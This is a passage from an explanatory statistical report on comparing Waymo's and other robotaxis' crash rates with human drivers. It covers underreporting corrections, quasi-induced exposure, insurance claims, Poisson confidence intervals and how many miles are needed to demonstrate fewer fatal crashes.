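Two differences passed. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a share of driverless cars' crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56 times. These ranges include cars with remote operators. Under the stricter definition of driverless, which selects almost only Waymo cars, the ranges are 0.09 to 0.32 for turning crashes and 0.16 to 0.42 for single-vehicle crashes.

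When any tow made a crash serious, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. In the last step, Jang ignored tows of the automated car, which left no serious reversing crashes and reduced same-direction sideswipes from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

The single-vehicle result is firmer than the turning result. A check against the form's structured fields showed that the language model found every single-vehicle crash but wrongly included some others. Correcting for this lowers the ratios further. Turning crashes cannot be checked against the form in the same way, so Jang calculated an upper limit by counting every collision with another vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio then stayed below 1 against the ordinary human data (0.57 to 0.76) but rose to 1.24 against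 the reweighted data. The turning result therefore still depends partly on the model having classified the narratives correctly.

Jang also cites a seemingly conflicting result from a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that accidents were 1.98 times as likely for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones when turning. The two results measure different things, because that study included driver assistance as well as ADS and compared the odds of an accident in matched conditions.

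Comparing the shares of each crash type cancels the total mileage but not differences in the kind of driving. A fleet whose route planner avoids left turns across traffic would have few turning crashes even if it handled those turns no better than people do. Reporting can also distort the shares. If people rarely call the police after hitting a pole, single-vehicle crashes make up too small a share of human drivers' recorded crashes, and the automated cars' advantage in that type is larger than it looks.

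### Using struck vehicles in place of miles

Quasi-induced exposure is a method from traffic research that uses one group of crashes to stand in for mileage. When a driver runs into the car ahead, which car gets hit is largely a matter of which cars are on the road. A fleet that drives twice as far should get hit from behind about twice as often. The number of times its cars are struck can therefore serve as a measure of exposure, and the number of times they strike someone else can be divided by it:

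striking ratio = rear-end crashes in which the fleet's car hit another ÷ rear-end crashes in which another car hit it

Suppose a fleet's cars rear-end other cars 12 times and are rear-ended 100 times, a ratio of 0.12. If the fleet doubles its driving, it should have about 24 and 200 such crashes, and the ratio stays the same. For human drivers taken together, the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car.

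In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. The ratio of hitting to being hit was 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Other definitions of a serious crash gave ratios from 0.077 to 0.150.

The method assumes that the fleet's own behaviour does not affect how often others hit it. If automated cars brake abruptly and get hit twice as often as a result, the denominator doubles and the striking ratio halves, although the cars are no better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. To check for this, Jang compared how often automated and human-driven cars were stationary at impact in rear-end crashes. The figures were 52% for automated cars and 65% for human-driven ones, so automated cars do not seem to be hit while stopped unusually often. But this check would miss cars that brake hard, since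 they may still be moving when the car behind hits them.

Waymo's mileage allows a better check of the assumption that its cars get hit from behind as often per mile as human-driven cars. Half of the human-driven cars in two-car rear-end crashes are the ones that strike. If the assumption is right and Waymo's cars hit others only 0.121 times as often as human-driven cars do, their total rate of rear-end crashes should be (1 + 0.121) ÷ 2, or 0.56 times the human rate. Waymo's figures for front-to-rear crashes give 0.52 for those with an injury and 0.60 for those with an airbag deployment. If abrupt braking had doubled the number of times Waymo's cars got hit, the result would be about 1.1. The check is rough because the periods and definitions differ, but it suggests that the assumption holds reasonably well for Waymo.

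A low striking ratio is not evidence about crashes without a second vehicle, such as hitting a pedestrian or a wall. Neither the ratio nor the crash mix shows whether a fleet crashes more often overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same ratio and the same mix.

Both methods also need data on many crashes. When Jang left Waymo out, the striking ratio for the remaining companies was 0.143, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.45. This suggests that their cars, too, are hit more often than they hit others, but the interval is too wide to compare them with Waymo or with each other.

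## How can automated vehicles be compared with human drivers who report less?

Most crash rates for human drivers come from police records, which leave out many minor crashes. A person who scrapes a parked car may leave a note or drive off, but a robotaxi company that fails to report the same scrape risks a federal penalty. Comparing police records directly with company reports therefore makes automated cars look worse than they are.

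### The size of the gap

Some human drivers' crashes are missing from police records for two reasons. First, state law generally doesn't require drivers to report a crash that injures nobody and causes little damage. In the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, a $700 dent was above Arizona's $300 threshold but below the $1,000 threshold in California and Texas. Second, drivers fail to report many crashes above the threshold, for instance to avoid a higher insurance premium, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in a study for NHTSA that Teoh and colleagues cite, estimated that over half of all US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with an injury, were not reported to the police.

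In the IIHS tables, the comparison depends heavily on which crashes are counted. After cleaning, the tables contain 372 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles. That works out to 7.4 crashes per million miles, a rate Teoh and colleagues don't calculate. Police recorded 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas, so Waymo's cars would appear to crash 83% more often than people. Teoh and colleagues count only the 64 Waymo crashes they judged police-reportable, which gives a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

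Human drivers' crash rates also look much higher in data that include minor crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares seven San Francisco crash rates for human ride-hail drivers, automated cars with a safety driver, and driverless cars. Even the lowest is 14.1 crashes per million miles, nearly six times the police-recorded rate for all drivers in the San Francisco area. Dense city traffic accounts for some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

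Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, compared companies' crash reports with human crash rates and concluded that robotaxis crashed more often than people. Waymo's researchers objected that the two sets of data had different reporting thresholds. The 372 crashes show that this mismatch is large enough to reverse a result, so a comparison that ignores it can't establish that robotaxis are more dangerous. The objection doesn't establish that they are safer, so researchers still have to estimate how many human crashes are missing from the data or decide which robotaxi crashes to leave out.

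### Scaling up the human crashes

One solution is to add the missing crashes to the human side:

corrected human rate = police-recorded rate ÷ (1 − share of crashes that go unreported)

If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the actual rate is about 1.5 times the police-recorded rate. For crashes with only property damage, the correction is larger and less certain. Waymo's safety page attributes two different figures for the unreported share to Blincoe and colleagues, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. These correspond to multipliers of 2.5 and 3.3.

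The table applies these corrections to the IIHS data, treating the few human crashes of unknown severity as property damage.

| Human benchmark | Waymo, all reported crashes per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded crashes only | 7.4 | 4.1 | +83% |
| Scaled up, 60% of property-damage crashes unreported | 7.4 | 8.6 | −13% |
| Scaled up, 69.7% unreported | 7.4 | 10.6 | −30% |

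The two rates would be equal if 51% of property-damage crashes went unreported. The conclusion about minor crashes therefore depends on a national estimate of underreporting, and nobody has measured how many crashes go unreported in these cities.

The method also assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that companies report. But in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. People may not think of such contacts as crashes, and may not mention them in the surveys used to make the estimates.

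Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. They called the comparison for all crashes with any damage or injury, however minor, inconclusive because they couldn't construct a matching human benchmark. When they left out Waymo's crashes with a speed change below 1 mph, about half of the total, nearly every comparison strongly favoured Waymo. However, they couldn't remove equally slight bumps from the human estimate, so this test may overstate Waymo's advantage.

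Scaling up works better for injury crashes because the correction is smaller. Jang reports that the same study found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. An error in the 32% figure would change the size of the injury reduction but not its direction, since Waymo's latest injury figures show a reduction of about 74% without the correction. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places and that its confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in the correction.

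### Counting only severe crashes

People rarely hide a crash that deploys an airbag or sends someone to hospital. If nearly all such crashes are recorded for both human drivers and automated vehicles, an analyst can compare the two without correcting for underreporting. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Kusano gave this reason for Waymo's focus on injuries. The drawback is that such crashes are rare.

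In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers applied this approach to 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. They matched the human data to Waymo's vehicle types, roads and locations, and divided the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for all three outcomes: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or death. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction in the number of crashes, with rates 96% lower for injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Waymo also had significantly lower rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the eleven types was significantly more frequent for Waymo.

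Waymo's safety page extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo (or the benchmark driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

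Only the injury row corrects for unreported human crashes. If people also conceal some airbag crashes, for example because the driver was drunk, the true reduction is larger than the table shows. The two airbag rows differ because in most of Waymo's airbag crashes, the airbag opened in another vehicle, as one would expect if other drivers often run into the back of a Waymo.

The serious-injury row depends on police reports, which Waymo obtains through public records requests. If a report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the severity as unknown and leaves the crash out of that row. The published figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even if three more serious crashes were waiting for a police report, the reduction would still be about 90%.

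Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a proper space. Police data don't include human-driven vehicles in these situations either, so the exclusion makes the comparison fairer. However, if robotaxis cause crashes without being touched more often than human drivers do, this method would miss it. For example, if a Waymo stops unexpectedly and two cars behind it collide with each other, neither the robotaxi rate nor the human benchmark includes the Waymo's part in the crash.

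### Judging whether a person would have called the police

Teoh and colleagues left the police records unadjusted and counted only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. This accounts for both the legal reporting threshold and people's reluctance to report, without requiring an estimate of how many human crashes are missing. However, it relies on the judgement of three people reading company narratives.

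They considered the impact, the damage, the likely reason for any tow and the kind of injury. They generally judged that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They treated every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable. They also put 39 uncertain crashes in a "maybe" category and counted them as reportable, which raised Waymo's rate. Without those crashes, the rate would have been 0.50 per million miles, 88% below the human rate.

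This method shouldn't be combined with scaling up human crash counts. Teoh and colleagues judged that 31 of the 56 minor-injury crashes in the IIHS sample, which covers all companies, were not reportable. Adding unreported injury crashes to the human count as well would correct twice for the same difference in reporting.

Across all companies, the share of crashes the researchers judged reportable rose with speed, from 14% when the automated car was stationary to 55% at 45 mph or more, which suggests that their judgements reflected severity. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* accuses IIHS of "statistical gymnastics". That worry is reasonable when a method sets aside most of the crashes, but Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if human drivers would have reported about 203 of the 372 driverless crashes, more than three times as many as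 the researchers thought.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the federal form, which can indicate whether police were involved. They found police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many automated-car crashes reach the police, but the figures don't really support that. Police were involved in about 180 crashes across the three groups, more than the 159 judged reportable, because the "not reportable" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes.

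However, the result holds under a stricter test. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, or 1.7 per million miles, which is 59% below the human rate. Including crashes that the researchers judged reportable but police did not attend raises the total to about 113, for a rate still 44% below the human one. Police may also attend minor robotaxi crashes that they would ignore between two private cars, so Waymo's rates here are probably too high.

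### Why the cities rank differently

The IIHS results vary greatly between cities. The injury column includes fatal crashes, of which Waymo had none.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes | Share of human crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −82% | 29% |
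| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% | 53% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% | 44% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | No Waymo crashes | 41% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% | 37% |

Austin can be ignored, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over the half a million miles that Waymo drove there. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that Waymo's small advantage in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the last two columns support this. More than half of police-recorded crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% around Phoenix. The most likely explanation is that police record fewer minor crashes in San Francisco, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes, which people report more reliably,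 Waymo's advantage is similar in all three larger areas, although Waymo had only five of these crashes in San Francisco.

Arizona's lower threshold has the opposite effect because it brings more minor human crashes into the Phoenix record, while the researchers applied the same test to every Waymo crash. The 76% for Phoenix may therefore be somewhat too high.

On Waymo's safety page, the ranking is almost reversed. San Francisco has the largest injury reduction of the five cities, at 90%, and Los Angeles has the smallest, at 65%. Waymo's injury rates are fairly close, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but its human benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A city's rank on either list depends more on how the analysts built the human benchmark than on how the cars drove.

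The overall IIHS result is less sensitive. Teoh and colleagues pooled the cities, so Los Angeles, where Waymo drove only about 5 million miles, supplies 41% of the human mileage. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction from 68% to 67%. Waymo did most of its driving in 2024, when human mileage in the federal statistics fell by 18% around Phoenix and rose by 29% around San Francisco, possibly because of a data error. Teoh and colleagues found that these changes didn't materially affect their conclusions.

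The study also covers only one company and four areas, with no freeways. Its human data include all vehicle types, although passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban driving. Some crash types are too rare for a useful comparison. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes. Waymo's page, which covers more than five times the mileage, lists 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected at its benchmark rate.

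### Using insurance claims

Insurers have records of crashes involving human drivers that were never reported to the police. Two studies by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party liability claims for automated vehicles and human drivers. In these claims, someone other than the insured party seeks compensation for damage or injury. Waymo summarises the results.

| Miles | Comparison group | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
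|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Human drivers | −76% | −100% |
| About 25 million | All insured vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| About 25 million | Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | −86% | −90% |

The last row shows that Waymo's advantage isn't just due to having newer cars. Newer human-driven cars had fewer claims, but the difference was small compared with Waymo's advantage.

This method assumes that victims are equally likely to claim against a robotaxi company and a private driver. They might pursue a large company more readily, which would make Waymo look worse. A company might also settle small claims itself before they enter an insurer's records, which would make it look better. Outsiders can't easily check either possibility because claims data are mostly private.

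Liability claims also measure something narrower than crash involvement. If a driver runs into a stationary Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer, but the other methods count this as a Waymo crash. Others hit Waymo's cars far more often than Waymo's cars hit them, so liability claims should show a larger reduction than police-reportable crashes do. The later study's 88% is higher than the 68% from IIHS, as expected.

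### How independent the evidence is

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes the IIHS research as independent, which is true of its method and funding but less true of its data. Teoh is the institute's director of statistical services, and the insurers that fund it have no obvious interest in flattering Waymo. IIHS and Waymo's researchers used the same federal crash reports, which Waymo wrote, and the same mileage, which Waymo published. Most of the driving also overlaps, since the IIHS study covers 50 million miles and Waymo's 2025 study covers 56.7 million.

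The agreement between them is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one team's way of aligning the records. It doesn't show that the mileage is correct or that no crash reports are missing. But for Waymo's true rate to equal the human rate in the IIHS data, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage about threefold or failed to report more than two thirds of its police-reportable crashes.

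### The remaining objections

Streetsblog's title suggests a different complaint, that human drivers set too low a bar. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. Waymo uses a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and always has eyes on the conflict, while Koopman favours a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. After a robotaxi crash near a school in Santa Monica, Koopman would ask whether the car had been cautious enough for a chaotic drop-off, even if it reacted quickly.

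Waymo replies that a crash rate for sober, attentive driving can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. It also argues that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring the effect on today's roads. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate and say that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a system "safe". The IIHS figures indicate that careful drivers would match Waymo only if they crashed less than a third as often as the average driver, even though no amount of care prevents every crash caused by others.

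Another objection concerns strange failures, such as a robotaxi driving into a scene where police have their guns drawn. A Bloomberg article by Zipper cites such cases as a reason for doubt. In response, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that the frequency of these failures should be compared with that of the human errors the cars avoid, and that by a wide range of measures, Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often. This is right for failures that end in a crash, because the crash rate already includes them. It is less convincing for a car that blocks an ambulance or enters a police scene without hitting anything, because crash rates exclude those events and judging them would require a separate count.

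The difference between Waymo's millions of miles and the billions people have driven matters less than critics suggest. The IIHS data include more than 900,000 human crashes, so chance hardly affects the human rate, and nearly all of the random uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. In Waymo's example, which uses 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, adding billions of miles to the human benchmark barely changes the confidence interval once the benchmark covers more than about 100 million. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. At the human rate, its miles in the IIHS data would have included only about one fatal crash.

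The favourable results also don't cover other companies. Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, 70 involved Cruise, Zoox or another company, and the study gives no rates for those companies. Waymo supports the institute's call for fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

### What the RAVE checklist asks for

Researchers have tried to agree on rules for such comparisons. The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, published in 2025, lists common problems in studies of automated vehicles' past crashes and ways to deal with them. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS wrote it with Kusano, Scanlon and others, and Waymo says work is under way to turn it into an international standard.

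One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the reporting differences between automated and human-driven vehicles. It also recommends aligning crashes and exposure by geography, road type and operating conditions, as Lin and colleagues explain. The table compares the two main sets of results on these points.

| What has to match | IIHS | Waymo's safety page |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of crash | Narratives judged against a police-report standard | Injury crashes, with human figures scaled up, and airbag and serious crashes without scaling |
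| Place | Whole urbanised areas | Counties, weighted by where Waymo drives |
| Road type | No interstates or freeways | Surface streets |
| Vehicle type | All vehicles in the human data | Passenger vehicles |
| Time of day | No adjustment | No adjustment |

The checklist also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because differences in miles per crash are easy to misread. In its example, one automated fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

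Waymo's researchers assessed their own 2025 study against the checklist in an online appendix, but a study can follow the checklist and still lack data, such as how many miles humans drive at each hour.

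## How certain is a rate based on few events?

Chance affects a crash rate even when the crashes, the miles and the human benchmark all match. In the IIHS data, Waymo had two police-reportable crashes in Austin, which put its rate 3% above the human rate. One fewer crash would have put it 48% below, and one more 55% above.

### The Poisson model and the exact interval

The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events that happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet would have μ crashes on average over some distance, the probability that it has exactly k is

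P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). At the human rate for Austin, Waymo's 0.555 million miles would produce 1.93 crashes on average. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no crashes about one time in seven, and four or more about one time in eight.

An analyst has the reverse problem of knowing k and wanting μ. The exact 95% confidence interval has two limits:

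- The lower limit is the μ at which k or more crashes would have a probability of only 2.5%.
- The upper limit is the μ at which k or fewer crashes would have a probability of only 2.5%.

For two crashes, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing these by 0.555 million miles gives a range of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles around the estimate of 3.6. Waymo's true rate in Austin could therefore have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

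The published crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis is based on 14 crashes in roughly 0.8 million miles, or 17.5 per million miles. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 29. Even the lower limit is far above the human police-reported rate of 4.06, so chance can't explain the gap, but differences in how the two rates define a crash may explain it.

| Crashes counted | 95% interval for the average count | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
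|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 30 |
| 14 | 7.7 to 23.5 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 49 to 82 | 1.7 |
| 648 | 599 to 700 | 1.2 |

The width of the confidence interval, relative to the estimated rate, depends only on the number of crashes, k. For counts above about 20, the margin on either side is roughly 2 ÷ √k times the rate, so halving it takes four times as many crashes.

### Zero events

If a fleet has had no events of some kind, its estimated rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. The probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 3. This gives the rule of three:

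upper 95% limit on the rate = 3 ÷ exposure

This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% at the upper end. The upper end of a two-sided interval is 3.7 ÷ exposure.

Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence for this result differs greatly between the three cities.

| Area | Million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest rate ratio by the rule of three |
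|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.3 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 1.6 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is almost certainly at least 70% below the benchmark. In Atlanta, it could be well above the benchmark.

### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has few. The human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles in the study would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record through 2024 was only weak evidence that it was safer. Ruling out the human rate would have taken 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

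In *Driving to Safety* (2016, cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025), Kalra and Paddock ask how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. The necessary distances were far out of reach then. As late as 2020, Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix, according to Teoh and colleagues. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so it covers 136 million miles in about eight months.

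A stricter target takes more miles to demonstrate. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the example of one failure per 100 million miles, which by the rule of three would require 300 million failure-free miles.

Each fatal crash also raises the distance needed to exclude the human rate:

| Fatal crashes so far | Million miles needed |
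|---|---|
| 0 | 136 |
| 1 | 215 |
| 2 | 286 |
| 3 | 352 |
| 4 | 415 |

Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by early October 2026, according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, and another killed a motorcyclist in Arizona later that year. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, CBS News, 2026). Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes, but they still belong in the count because the figure for human drivers includes every driver involved in a fatal crash, whoever caused it.

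Waymo's published total of 271.3 million miles ends in June 2026 and excludes Dallas, so only two of these crashes fall within it. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. The rate ratio is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.2. Waymo's cars have probably been in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have been, but the interval includes 1, so the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

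This could change quickly in either direction. With three fatal crashes, the fleet would have passed the required 352 million miles around mid-November at its present pace. On 16 November, a car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and the car's driver was taken to hospital in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026). If that driver died, the requirement would rise to 415 million miles. The human rate comes from whole urbanised areas in 2021 to 2024, so a proper test would first have to match it to where Waymo drives.

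### Complete reporting against narrow intervals

People report severe crashes more completely than minor ones, but severe crashes are rarer, so the intervals around their rates are wider. Teoh and colleagues could assume that the federal file included every fatal crash, because the press would have covered any that were missing. The table uses Waymo's figures through June 2026 and, for fatal crashes, the IIHS rate for human drivers.

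| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Death | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.04 to 1.2 |

The injury row has the narrowest interval but relies on the correction for unreported human crashes. For a fleet of Waymo's size, airbag deployments are a good compromise, because their benchmark uses no correction and there are enough of them for a fairly narrow interval. The interval for serious injuries is wide in relative terms but lies far below 1, because Waymo's rate is so much lower than the human rate. A smaller fleet would have too few serious crashes to show even a large difference.

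### Errors in the miles and in the reporting

Rearranging the basic relation between reports and risk shows how errors in the miles and the reporting affect a rate:

true event rate = reports ÷ (exposure × reporting probability)

An error in either quantity in the denominator carries straight through to the rate. If an analyst can state each uncertainty as a factor (for example, "within a factor of 1.25 either way, with 95% confidence") and the errors are independent, the factors combine as follows:

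combined factor = exp √[ (1.96² ÷ reports) + (ln exposure factor)² + (ln reporting factor)² ]

ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. Dividing the estimated rate by the combined factor gives the lower end of the approximate 95% interval, and multiplying the rate by the factor gives the upper end.

Suppose a manufacturer reports 400 Level 2 crashes. The cars drove about 200 million miles with the system on, and the manufacturer learns of about half the crashes. The estimated rate is 400 ÷ (200 × 0.5), or 4 crashes per million miles.

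| Source of error | Plausible values | Factor | Interval from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 400 reports | 1.10 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Exposure | 160 to 250 million miles | 1.25 | 3.2 to 5.0 |
| Reporting probability | 0.36 to 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.9 to 5.6 |
| All three | | 1.52 | 2.6 to 6.1 |

The combined interval is more than four times as wide as the one from chance alone. Collecting four times as many reports over four times the distance would only narrow it to between 2.7 and 6.0. A better estimate of the reporting probability would narrow it much more.

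Both kinds of error matter in published rates. Jang calculated a rate for Waymo in four cities, for which chance alone gives an interval of 5.2 to 6.0 crashes per million miles. The rate based on Waymo's city totals is 4.8, which is below both that interval and the range that Jang's mileage limits allow. Carrying an uncertainty through the formula helps only if the stated range is wide enough.

For the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, the interval that accounts only for chance is 79% to 85%. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the estimated reduction is 74%, which is again outside the interval, so uncertainty about the size of that correction could easily matter more than chance.

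### Crashes that come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that crashes happen independently. In the Phoenix crash of 16 November, the impact pushed one stopped Waymo into another, so a rate based on crashed vehicles would include two for a single event.

A fault that many cars share can cause larger clusters. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it wasn't approved to use, and it stopped just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell onto a road below. If a similar error affected the whole fleet for a week, several such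 crashes could happen close together. A fault that is always present raises the average rate but doesn't by itself cause clusters.

Statisticians call variation beyond what the Poisson model predicts overdispersion. One way to measure it is to divide the crashes into groups, such as cities or weeks:

dispersion = sum over groups of [(observed − expected)² ÷ expected] ÷ (number of groups − 1)

A dispersion near 1 fits the Poisson model. Based on the mileage in Waymo's city totals, if Waymo's 648 crashes in Jang's data had followed one common rate, San Francisco would have had about 203 and Phoenix 182. They had 254 and 134, and the dispersion across the four cities is 8.8. With Jang's mileage it is 38, because errors in mileage raise the dispersion just as real differences between cities do.

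The simplest remedy is to multiply the interval's width by the square root of the dispersion, a factor of about 3 here. The interval around 4.8 crashes per million miles then runs from 3.8 to 6.0 instead of 4.4 to 5.2. The wider interval suits a question about cities in general. The narrower one is adequate for the average over the miles Waymo drove in these four cities, where differences between cities don't matter, unless crashes also cluster within a city.

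Jang uses a more thorough remedy, a hierarchical model that gives each city its own rate but estimates it partly from the other cities' data. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, and the model did far better than one that assumed a common rate. But its 95% interval for a new service in Denver still runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. More crashes in the same four cities would narrow this interval only a little, because four cities are too few to show how much rates vary between cities.

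If crashes share a cause, an analyst can also calculate the rate's uncertainty interval by counting causes instead of crashes. Five crashes from one faulty map update would then count as one independent event in the interval calculation, though all five still belong in the rate.

### Software that changes during the count

The Poisson model also assumes a constant rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that this assumption may not hold when a company updates its software or the surroundings change. Combining data from several software versions gives an average rate weighted by mileage. If an old version has 100 crashes in 100 million miles and a new one has 20 in 10 million, the combined rate is 1.09 crashes per million miles, although the rate has doubled from 1 to 2.

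Waymo combines all its driverless miles for most of its results, arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power. In the IIHS data, for example, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a rate ratio of 0.67. With only 16 and 47 crashes in those years, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, so the software may have improved or the difference may be due to chance.

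The Los Angeles Times reports a much steeper fall, from about 57 Waymo crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Better software can't account for all of that. Waymo drove 9 million driverless miles in 2023, so a rate of 57 would mean about 520 crashes that year. That is more than the 488 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept for all of 2021 to 2024, with and without safety drivers. The 2023 figure probably divides crashes by too few miles, and the reporting threshold also rose in 2025.

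The usual remedy is to estimate a rate for each version or period, with each estimate based partly on data from the others, as Jang's model does for software versions. This requires mileage by version, but Jang's sources give it only by city. The model gives the main version a crash rate about 14 to 16 times those of the other two, and this difference may come from how the miles were divided among versions. That division may also explain why the model's median forecasts for new cities, 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, are far below the rate in any of the four existing cities.

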